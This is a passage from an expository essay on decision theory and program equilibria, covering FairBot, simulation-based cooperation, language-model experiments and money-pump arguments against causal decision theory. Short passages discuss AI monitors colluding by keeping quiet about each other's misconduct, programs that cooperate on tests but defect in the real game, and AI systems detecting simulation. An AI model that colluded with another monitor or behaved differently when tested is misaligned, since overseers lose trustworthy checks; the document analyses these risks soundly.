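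Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is harder to see because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that both will search until they reach the limit and then defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either predicted mutual defection or reached the right answer by an invalid argument.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 explains why FairBot cooperates with itself. Let p be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If p has a short enough proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes p true. The formal system can prove this from FairBot's code. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if p is provable, then p is true" can also prove p. A proof of p therefore exists, both FairBots find it, and both cooperate.

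The theorem seems too good to be true, but the argument for it is short:

1. Logicians know how to construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then p is true".
2. Suppose that L is provable. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that L is provable.
3. Together, L and the fact that L is provable imply p. So if L is provable, p is provable too.
4. We already have "if p is provable, then p is true". So if L is provable, p is true.
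5. That is exactly what L means, so we have just proved L. By step 3, p is provable as well.

Neither FairBot has to move first, because the proof avoids an endless series of thoughts about thoughts. Mihály Bárász and colleagues had used this idea in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), but their programs could search proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch showed that the argument still works when proof length is limited. He also proved that, under some technical conditions, any two programs will cooperate if each is built to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, and both have large enough limits. The programs may differ in language, style and length.

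Changing a program's default act can have an unexpected effect. FairBot's mirror image cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though its rule seems more generous than FairBot's. If "this program defects against its copy" has a short proof, each copy finds the proof and defects, so Löb's theorem guarantees mutual defection.

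Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out what happens when FairBot meets its mirror image. In their formal system, exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and turns any proof into an equally long proof. The two programs' proof searches therefore succeed or fail together. They can't both succeed, because FairBot would then have proved that the mirror image cooperates when it defects. So both searches fail, and each program plays its default move. FairBot defects and gets 5, and the mirror image cooperates and gets 0.

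FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. But to check that FairBot passes, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation would fail, and Duclaux and colleagues explain that this takes a stronger formal system than the one FairBot searches in.

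All these programs also rely on proving things about their opponents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such proofs may be difficult or impossible when the opponent is a large neural network.

### Cooperating by simulation

Running a program is usually easier than proving something about it. A program could simulate its opponent and copy whatever the opponent does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's (2019) program in *Robust program equilibrium* avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result.

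When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each run has a probability ε of ending the chain, so the chance of more than n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the average is 1/ε. If ε is 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and the chance of more than 100 is about 0.6 percent. The last run in the chain cooperates, the run that started it copies this, and so on back to the original program. Both players' programs therefore always cooperate.

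Now suppose a player submits a program that always defects. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε, which gives her 5. Otherwise it simulates her program, sees it defect and defects too, which gives her 1. On average she gets

$$5\varepsilon + 1(1-\varepsilon) = 1 + 4\varepsilon$$

This is less than 3 when ε is below one half. At 0.05, she gets only 1.2.

For an equilibrium, however, ε has to be smaller still, because her program can also randomise. Suppose it defects in a small fraction d of its runs, with a fresh random draw each time. Defecting against a cooperator gains her 2, so she gains about 2d. But the simulated runs also defect with probability d, which makes Oesterheld's program (1 − ε)d less likely to cooperate, and she loses 3 whenever it defects instead of cooperating. Occasional defection therefore raises her expected payoff if 2 is greater than 3(1 − ε), or equivalently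 if ε is above one third. At or below one third, she can't do better than always cooperating.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, with the simulation in place of the opponent's last move. If 1 − ε replaces the discount factor δ, the limit of one third on ε is the same condition as the threshold of two thirds on δ for tit for tat in the repeated game. Oesterheld also gives a method for turning other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single round.

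A smaller ε reduces what defectors can gain but makes the chain of simulations longer. The program works with opponents written quite differently, including FairBot. It is less suited to games with three or more players, because each program would have to simulate at least two others, each of which would simulate at least two more, and with a small ε the number of simulations could grow without end. Cooper and colleagues showed that simulating programs can sustain a wide range of outcomes in such games if they all have access to the same random numbers. They also proved that without shared random numbers, simulating programs can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

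### What a CDT agent should submit

A CDT agent would defect if she chose an act in the Prisoner's Dilemma directly. In a program game, she submits a program that the other player's program reads, so her choice affects what the other program does. She can therefore have an ordinary causal reason to submit a cooperative program.

Suppose she thinks that the other player has submitted Oesterheld's program with probability v, and otherwise a program that always defects. Her options are worth

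$$U(\text{Oesterheld's program}) = 3v + (1-\varepsilon)(1-v)$$
$$U(\text{always defect}) = (1+4\varepsilon)v + (1-v)$$

The cooperative program is better when v is above ε/(2 − 3ε), which is about 2.7 percent if ε is 0.05. So she needs to see only a small chance that the other player has submitted a program that responds to her code. If she thought instead that most people submit programs that always cooperate, she would submit one that defects and get 5.

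Critch raises a puzzle about two FairBots that are running on separate computers in separate rooms and will print their answers at the same moment. Neither printed answer can affect the other, so from a purely causal point of view, each FairBot would do better to print "defect" at the end. Its opponent would still cooperate, and its player would get 5 instead of 3.

Critch considers this reasoning misplaced. No program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates with it, so FairBot's opponents can't get the payoff of 5. He concludes that CDT is inadequate for programs that reason about one another's code.

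A causalist can accept the point about FairBot without accepting the conclusion. The player made her choice when she submitted FairBot, and at that time that choice could still affect the other program. FairBot then carries out her choice, much as the bank carries out the traveller's irrevocable order. She would gain 2 by secretly changing the printed answer, but then the other program would not have read the program that really played.

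The puzzle is more serious for a program that decides by CDT. If it reads its opponent's code and then calculates which act has the best effects, it will take the opponent's output as fixed and defect, unless its calculation allows for the chance that it is only a copy the opponent is simulating, whose output would affect what the opponent does. FairBot will find no proof that the CDT program cooperates, and Oesterheld's program will usually find that it defects. The CDT program's owner gets 1 against FairBot and 1 + 4ε against Oesterheld's program, when she could have had 3.

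A CDT agent who chooses a program in advance will therefore not choose one that runs on CDT. The same preference leads her to build Son of CDT. But it doesn't help a CDT program whose opponents already have its code, which is the trading agent's position in Retro Blackmail.

### Paying to simulate the other player

Simulation may require money or computing time. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn exactly what the other will do. The other player can't tell whether it has been simulated.

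In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage the money. If Bobble has instructed the assistant to cooperate, the assistant makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. Bobble could instead have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a test environment, and then hand over her savings only if it cooperates there. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

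| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the programmer, Bobble would defect if Alice trusted it, so she walks out and neither gains anything. The programmer makes cooperation possible, but Alice can't simulate Bobble every time in equilibrium. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by trusting it without simulating it. But if she always did that, Bobble would always defect.

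So both have to randomise. Let s be the probability that Alice simulates Bobble, and suppose that she otherwise trusts it. Bobble gets 25 if it cooperates and 150(1 − s) if it defects. Bobble will randomise only if these are equal, so Alice must simulate with probability 5/6.

Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice is indifferent between trusting blindly and simulating when

$$25(1-d) - 100d = 25(1-d) - 7$$

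so d is 0.07. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, and both are better off than if she had walked out. Another equilibrium remains in which Bobble defects at least 72 percent of the time and Alice walks out without bothering to simulate.

Cheaper simulation makes Bobble defect less often, but it doesn't make Alice simulate more often. If simulation costs c thousand dollars, Bobble defects with probability c/100, while Alice still simulates five times out of six. Her probability doesn't depend on c because it has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble doesn't pay for the simulation. Alice gains 25 − 1.25c thousand dollars on average, so she would rather walk out if simulation costs more than $20,000.

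Kovařík and colleagues observe that Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker resemble this game, except that the predictor's behaviour is fixed. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, the driver always studies the traveller's face.

They prove that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, sufficiently cheap simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players. In other games, simulation can harm one player or both. Suppose a man invites a woman to start a business that would be worth 100 to each of them. She would keep her profits in an account with a random four-letter password. If he guesses it, he ends up with 200 and she with −10, but a wrong guess puts him in jail, which is worth −999 to him. He won't try, because there are 456,976 possible passwords, so they go into business. If he can cheaply simulate her choice of password,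 he will steal the money. She foresees this and turns him down, so each loses the 100. He would be better off if he could bind himself not to simulate her.

Simulation can also harm the player who uses it, even when it takes no resources. In Chicken, if a driver is certain to simulate her opponent and then choose her best response, she lets him commit first. He goes straight, and she has to swerve.

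Kovařík and colleagues assume that simulation is perfectly accurate. They warn that in practice Bobble might give Alice fake code or change the code after she has tested it, and that a capable AI system might be able to tell when it is being simulated.

### Language models that write and read programs

Until recently, theorists wrote nearly all the programs in this literature by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether large language models could do this instead. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time with every meaningful name in the code replaced by a random string. Models did worse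 on strategies that involved chance.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. In each, both agents saw their opponent's program from the previous stage and wrote a new one. The two new programs then played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or of a more complicated game about collecting coins. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. They repeated each pairing ten times.

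The agents responded to what they read. A second language model, acting as judge, classed only 9.9 percent of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. But the programs themselves made less use of the opponent's code after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they came to resemble tit for tat, reacting to the moves the opponent had already made.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which kinds of agent would spread if successful ones became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. Because the programs played ten rounds at a time, ordinary reciprocity could explain much of the cooperation. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether reading each other's code would lead language models to cooperate in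 a single round.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to repeatedly rewrite one player's program as a best response to the other players' code, with feedback from payoffs and software tests. They report success in several coordination games and a foraging task. Players in those games mainly need to match their plans, so the results don't show what would happen when each player could gain by defecting.

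### Signals of similarity

Two AI agents that can't read each other's code may still know that they tend to make the same decisions. They are then rather like the psychological twins. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. They collected ten answers from each model at each level of similarity.

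When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine models went from always defecting at a score of 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 percent when the score was 80 percent, but it never cooperated at the highest scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

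Kundu and colleagues propose a simple model of this behaviour, in which b is the chance that if one player changed her plan, the other would make the same change. With the payoffs used here, a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects 5 − 4b, by the same calculation as for a defecting twin. When b is above one half, this is less than the 3 she would get from mutual cooperation.

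If b equals 1 − ε, this is the same amount that a defector gets against Oesterheld's program. But Oesterheld's program defects because it has run the defector's program, whereas a similar player would happen to defect too. Kundu and colleagues note that a causal decision theorist who regards the similarity as a mere correlation will defect whatever the score. Many of the models' written explanations treated the score as the probability that the other player would choose the same act, which is how an EDT agent would reason.

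The models did not reliably take into account what the score meant. In a further test, Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from a particular set of questions, which in two cases were random dice rolls or coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more when this meaningless score was higher. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored it but sometimes cooperated when it reached 100 percent.

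Real similarity scores gave mixed results. When Kundu and colleagues measured how often the models agreed on questions about morality or personality, and told the models these scores, the models achieved about 72 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. They achieved less than 2 percent when the scores came from a very difficult exam, on which their answers differed widely. A similarity score can therefore lead many current models to cooperate, but someone could also invent a high score to exploit them. A CDT agent that met such a model only once would have a causal reason to invent one.

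### Partial transparency and collusion

Duclaux and colleagues developed a general theory for players who know something about each other's programs but can't read them in full. In their version of a program game, each program receives probabilities for which program its opponent might be. Under full transparency, these probabilities always identify the opponent, and under no transparency, they never depend on which program the opponent is.

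They prove that partial information makes no difference if each player can always replace her program with another that looks the same to her opponent but performs whichever act she likes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose program cooperates could then substitute an identical-looking one that defects. The other program would still cooperate, and she would gain 2. Without randomisation over programs, program equilibria can then sustain only the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection.

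To see how much information is enough, Duclaux and colleagues calculated the outcomes for a set of eight programs, including FairBot. They used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Under full transparency, some equilibria had full cooperation, some had partial cooperation and some had no cooperation. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players used FairBot at least one ninth of the time. In simulations where more successful programs became more common over time, every population ended up cooperating fully.

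They then varied transparency, the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, and caution, how probable it must be that the opponent deserves cooperation before a program cooperates. Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8 and information about how programs behave, no equilibrium involved any cooperation at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population cooperated fully at 0.48. With a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only under full transparency.

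The sharp thresholds may be specific to this small set of simple programs. The outcomes of two of the pairings also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Duclaux and colleagues assumed one answer for their main results. Under the other answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues consider cases where cooperation between the players is bad for everyone else. Suppose a company uses two AI systems to check each other's work, and each would gain by reporting the other's misconduct. The systems are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating means keeping quiet. A company that wants them to report each other has a reason to limit what they can learn about each other.

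The same theory applies when others test a program without reading its code. If the program can tell the tests from the real game, its owner can submit one that cooperates on every test and defects in the real game. Testing therefore gives her a causal reason to submit a reliable program only if the program cannot tell the two apart.

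## Judging whether being unable to bind oneself excuses the losses

A CDT agent often cannot bind herself by submitting a program or posting a bond, and has no warning that someone is about to predict her. If she then loses money, a defender of CDT can blame her circumstances instead of her theory, since she would have avoided the loss if she could have bound herself earlier. This excuse has to cover cases in which she gives away money she could have kept.

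### Two boxes for a dollar each

In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent gains $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, designed a case in which she loses money on average. A seller offers her two closed boxes for $1 each, and she may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy. They both believe his prediction is right with probability 0.75.

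A buyer finds $3 in her box only if the seller predicted her choice incorrectly, which has a 25% chance of happening. She pays $1 and gets back 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so her expected loss is $0.25. Declining costs nothing, and EDT recommends it.

CDT recommends buying. Let p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller expected her to buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ her probability that he expected her to buy neither. Box 1 holds money if he expected her to buy box 2 or nothing, so its chance of holding money is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 the chance is p₀ + p₁. Added together, these come to

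$$(p_0+p_2)+(p_0+p_1) = 1+p_0 \ge 1$$

At least one box therefore has a 50 percent or greater chance of holding money. She cannot influence what is in it now, so the causal expected value of buying it is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Whatever her probabilities are, she finds a box worth buying. Once she has paid for it, her purchase is evidence that the seller predicted it, so she thinks the box has only a 25 percent chance of holding money and regrets buying it.

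The seller doesn't need to predict very well. If he is right 55 percent of the time, he can use $2.10 instead of $3. At least one box still has a causal value of $0.05 or more, but buyers get back only 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a suitable amount exists whenever the seller predicts better than chance. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that predicts people's moves and had reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

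### Paying twenty cents to avoid the offer

Suppose the seller makes his prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, he tells the buyer that he will cancel the offer if she pays him $0.20. She cannot commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

A CDT agent reasons backwards from Tuesday, when she knows she will buy a box, though perhaps not which one. On Monday she views that purchase as an outsider would and expects to lose $0.25 on it. So she pays the $0.20, although she could have kept all her money by refusing both offers.

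Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of deals that someone accepts one at a time although together they guarantee her a loss. The loss is certain even though the seller's predictions may be wrong, and he doesn't have to predict what she will do on Monday. An EDT agent who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would pay him too, so she is vulnerable because of Tuesday's purchase.

A causalist might compare this to the Newcomb chooser, who before the prediction prefers taking one box and afterward prefers taking both. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that such a conflict is not a strong objection to CDT, because EDT agents have similar ones. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an EDT agent who has not yet looked wants to bind herself to taking one box, but once she has looked, she wants both. The CDT agent's preference changes after she loses her influence over the prediction, and the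 EDT agent's changes after she sees the money. Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller has already made his prediction, and the buyer learns nothing new. Her view of the purchase changes only because it has become her present choice.

Being able to bind herself would help her only if she had that ability early enough. We assume the seller still predicts her purchase with 75 percent accuracy.

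| What the CDT agent can do | Result |
|---|---|
| Bind herself before Sunday | She commits to buying nothing and loses $0 |
| Bind herself on Monday | She commits to buying a box and loses $0.25 on average |
| Pay on Monday, but not bind herself | She pays and loses $0.20 for certain |

By Monday she can no longer influence the prediction, so the argument for buying on Tuesday also supports binding herself to buy. If she can bind herself on Monday, she therefore trades a certain loss of $0.20 for a larger average loss. If she first hears of the seller on Monday, we can't blame her losses on an inability to bind herself.

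### Tossing a coin, and what the buyer should believe

The buyer could toss a coin to decide which box to buy. If the seller cannot foresee how it will land, the buyer finds money half the time and gains $0.50 on average. But CDT never gives her a positive reason to toss the coin. It can at most leave her indifferent between the two boxes, and she might then break the tie by always taking the first in alphabetical order, which the seller can foresee.

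The seller can also leave both boxes empty for anyone he expects to toss a coin. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a buyer who thinks he expects her to toss a coin will also think the boxes are empty, and will decline. They solve this by letting the seller watch her and empty the boxes if he sees her randomise. Tossing the coin then causes her to lose her dollar, so CDT rules it out. She goes back to choosing a box outright and loses $0.25 on average, as before.

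One could also defend her by saying that she should revise her beliefs as she makes up her mind. If she is confident that she will buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. If she is confident that she will decline, both boxes probably hold $3, and buying either looks like a bargain. None of her three options is ratifiable, so a rule of choosing a ratifiable option doesn't help her decide.

A more promising reply is that she should not have exact probabilities in a case like this. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest she might consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. She could then judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Each box then looks like a bad purchase, so she buys neither. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that gets her $1,000 more on every set of probabilities.

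She can decline the seller's offer and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing beats one-boxing in every state, while neither purchase beats declining in every state. A friend who had looked inside Newcomb's opaque box would advise her to take both boxes whatever he saw. A friend who had looked inside the seller's boxes would also tell her to buy, since at least one of them always holds $3, but he would have to tell her which one. She does not know which one he would name, and she usually picks the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case devastating for orthodox CDT. That seems right about the formula that assigns a single probability to each state, but a causalist could give up that formula and keep the dominance argument for two-boxing.

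### Newcomb insurance

Arif Ahmed attacked the dominance argument in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). Causalists tell a one-boxer that she could have done better, since both boxes together always hold more than the one she took. Ahmed thought that if this complaint is fair against a single act, it is also fair against a series of acts, and he described a case in which it applies to a series of acts by CDT agents.

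A chooser faces Newcomb's two boxes, but the transparent one is empty and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that box. After she has chosen, and before anyone opens the opaque box, she must bet on whether he predicted her choice correctly. If she bets that he was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that he was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are:

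| Plan | He expected one box | He expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the predictor is 90 percent accurate. At the second stage, a bet that he was right is worth 0.9 × $25 − 0.1 × $75 = $15, and a bet that he was wrong is worth −$15. So she will bet that he was right, and she can foresee this at the first stage. Let p be her probability that he expected her to take one box. Taking one box is worth $200p − $75, and taking both is worth $25. She should therefore take one box if p is above one half, and both otherwise.

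Whether she takes one box or both, if she bets that the predictor was right, she would have got $50 more in both columns by making the other choice of boxes and betting that he was wrong. Ahmed acknowledged that EDT agents are open to the same complaint, because they take one box and bet that the predictor was right. He only wanted to show that the complaint gives nobody a reason to prefer CDT.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2021) replies that the complaint is fair only when the agent controls the alternative. At the first stage, the chooser does not control her later bet, just as a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not control the other player's choice. The chooser who took one box was never in a position to get the $175. If she had taken both, she would still have bet that the predictor was right, and would probably have received $25 instead of $125.

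Schwarz admits that it seems odd for the best plan to depend on whether the chooser makes her two choices together or one after the other, since she may have the same desires and beliefs about the world at both stages. He answers that she controls both choices only if she makes them together.

Neal doubts that the case could realistically arise. If a participant uses CDT to choose a whole plan, dominance leaves her with the two plans in which she bets that the predictor was wrong. Like the man in Damascus, whichever choice she leans towards, she finds that the other looks better. Neal imagines that she has a button that switches her choice, and that her choice becomes final at a moment she can't foresee. She would keep pressing the button, and the outcome would depend on when she happened to press it last. A predictor who knew only facts such as her age and grades could not forecast this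 with the accuracy of more than 75 percent that the case requires. Neal thinks the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts in detail, and that CDT would then recommend taking one box and betting that the predictor was right, because she might be the simulation, whose choice determines the prediction.

This difficulty seems to affect only participants who believe they can settle their later bet in advance. A participant who expects to bet on the predictor has no reason to keep pressing the button, because leaning towards one box makes taking one box look even better. Ahmed's case could therefore arise among people who plan by backward induction.

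Here too, binding does not help if it comes after the prediction. At 90 percent accuracy, people who take one box and bet that the predictor was right average $105. Those who take one box and bet that he was wrong get $75, and those who take both and bet that he was wrong lose $5 on average. A CDT agent who could bind herself to a whole plan before the prediction would choose the plan that averages $105, but after the prediction she would use dominance to rule it out.

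### Satan's Apple and the binding defence

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, describes a disaster that doesn't involve a predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first is half of the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. He offers Eve the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later and the third 15 seconds after that, so that within two minutes he has offered her every piece. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she has to leave the Garden of Eden and loses 10. She believes that her decision about each piece neither influences her other decisions nor gives her evidence about them.

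Eve will accept either infinitely many of the pieces after the first or only finitely many. Taking the first piece cannot change which of these happens, so it gains her one half in either case, and she should take it. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she eats the whole apple and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing every piece. She can foresee this, but she can't work backwards from the last piece because there isn't one.

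EDT leads Eve to the same result. She would be safe if she could bind herself in advance to stop at some point. If she stopped after ten pieces, for example, she would get 1,023/1,024 of the apple and stay in Eden. There is no best place to stop, since one more piece is always slightly better, but any late stopping point would be good enough.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne do not blame Eve's decision rule. They conclude that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Meacham quotes this conclusion and generalizes it as the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The three confirmed to him that this was what they meant.

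### What else the defence would excuse

Meacham tests the principle by applying it to other disputes, starting with the "why ain'cha rich?" argument that one-boxers end up richer. One reply is that EDT agents also end up poorer in some cases. Gibbard and Harper used a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. An EDT agent takes both boxes whatever she sees, so she usually gets $1,000, while someone who always leaves the $1,000 behind usually gets $1 million.

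Arntzenius added an example in which the Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times, with a 90 percent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the gambler whether she will win it. A CDT agent ignores the prediction because it has no effect on the game. She always bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7 over the series. An EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox, because she would rather win $2 than $1 if she hears that she will win, and would rather lose $1 than $2 if she hears that she will lose. She can expect to lose $7 over the series.

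Neither example counts against EDT if the Binding Principle is true. An EDT agent who could bind herself would commit to taking one box before she looked, and to betting on the Yankees before she heard from the predictor. So Arntzenius cannot use his own baseball example if he accepts his own defence of Eve. The argument against the causalists still holds, however, because the principle does not always excuse a CDT agent who loses in Newcomb's original problem. If the predictor made his prediction before she was born, she will take both boxes even if she can bind herself to any choice.

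The principle would also rule out some objections to CDT. In Reed Richter's version of Death in Damascus, the man starts out halfway between the two cities, an hour's walk from each. He has five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still in the desert. Each time he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there and turns back. He wanders for four hours, tired and thirsty, before hurrying to the nearer city. He would have walked straight to one city if he could have bound himself, so the principle implies that his wandering is no objection to CDT.

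Skyrms asked in 1982 whether a decision rule would recommend itself to someone choosing which rule to follow. In Satan's Apple, CDT would not, because by its own standards Eve would do much better following a rule of taking only the first hundred pieces. EDT fails the same test when Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Under the Binding Principle, neither failure matters. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne needed the principle only for Satan's Apple, but it would also end several long-running debates without anyone considering whether the objections in them were good.

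### From "binding would help" to "the rule is not at fault"

Meacham thinks we should reject the principle. He compares it to some causalists' reply to Death in Damascus, that the man would be fine if he had a coin whose fall Death could not foresee. This is true, but a man with such a coin has a different problem and a 50 percent chance of survival. We want to know how well CDT guides the original man, who has no coin. Similarly, giving Eve the power to bind herself gives her new options. CDT may guide her well when she has them, but we can't infer from that how well it guides her when she doesn't. Being omniscient would help her too, but nobody thinks we may ignore a theory's bad results for people who are not omniscient.

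He does accept a weaker principle, that if no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, the result is not a fault in any particular rule. This does not excuse CDT, because other rules do avoid these results. Under Meacham's own theory, which tells agents to act as they would have bound themselves to act, Eve may stop in time. In the case of the seller's boxes, an EDT agent keeps her dollar, so we don't need a new theory.

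Nothing physically prevents Eve from refusing the eleventh piece. She accepts it because she follows her decision rule, which undermines the defence someone might offer that she can't be at fault for going on because she cannot stop. Meacham describes someone who knows how a coin landed but will forget before she can bet on it, someone who will stop caring about other people's happiness and care only about money, and an alcoholic who expects to start drinking if he goes to a bar. Binding would protect these people from lost information, changed values or a lapse, none of which their decision rules cause. Eve forgets nothing, wants the same things throughout and follows her rule without lapses, so she needs binding only to protect her from the rule itself. The same is true of the buyer on Monday, who expects to lose money on Tuesday by doing what CDT recommends.

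A causalist can accept all this and still think that Eve's rule is correct. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that every time Eve takes a piece, she does the act with the best effects. He thinks people who judge rationality only by the effects of single acts should stop looking for excuses and accept that rational agents sometimes end up in disaster. A causalist who accepts that does not need the binding defence, and the defence seems too weak to reassure other causalists.

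### Who ends up richer

Greene thinks we should judge decision theories by how well their followers do. He compares this to a drug trial, in which researchers vary the treatment, hold everything else constant and measure the result. In Newcomb's problem, we could vary the act and hold the contents of the boxes constant, in which case two-boxers would get $1,000 more. Or we could vary the decision theory that people follow before the predictor examines them. Their theory affects the prediction, so those whose theory recommends taking one box would usually get $1 million. Both experiments measure causal effects, and Greene thinks the dispute about Newcomb's problem is about which of them to run.

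He prefers the second because he finds it odd to regard rationality as a handicap. He thinks the people who tend to do best, setting aside differences in ability, false beliefs and luck, should be the most rational. He defended the same connection in his dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), arguing that it lets us predict that rational people will tend to do better than irrational people whose beliefs are equally accurate.

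Causalists usually reply, as Gibbard and Harper do, that Newcomb's predictor is good at predicting irrational behaviour and pays generously for it, so irrational people get rich. Meacham finds this reply consistent but unpersuasive, because a defender of EDT will deny that one-boxing is irrational. Greene adds that the predictor pays people for being likely to take one box, whatever their reasons, and not for being irrational. Greene's test does exclude a different kind of case, such as a demon who kills everyone who follows CDT, just as no one would reject a flu treatment because somebody had poisoned the patients who received it.

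The reply is even weaker for the two $1 boxes, because the seller does not reward anyone for declining. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that any decision theory can earn less than a rival if somebody pays people for following the rival. But such payments are not a general way to make agents hand over money they could have kept, as the CDT buyer does.

Causalists have a better reply to some comparisons of who ends up richer. Neal considers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can send the other $1 million or take $1,000 for herself. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and everyone plays against someone from her own group. In the first group 90 percent cooperate, and in the second 10 percent do.

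| | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|
| First group | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Second group | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| Both groups together | $820,000 | $181,000 |

Cooperators are far richer overall because most of them belong to the first group, but within each group defectors are $1,000 richer. If a player cannot choose her group, the overall figures give her no causal reason to cooperate. But when a predictor examines the player herself, the theory she follows helps determine how he treats her. Greene's test counts his treatment of her as an effect of her theory, whereas a causalist who compares only acts regards it as already settled.

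Greene accepts that his causal test does not apply if the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born. Her decision theory could not have affected the prediction, so her poverty would reflect on whatever produced her and not on how she makes decisions. Meacham found that the binding defence could not excuse CDT in this same case. Under the Binding Principle, the CDT agent has an excuse if she would have avoided the loss by binding herself before the prediction. But under Greene's standard, that is when her theory is most clearly at fault, because following a different theory then would also have avoided the loss.

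## Choosing by policy instead of by act

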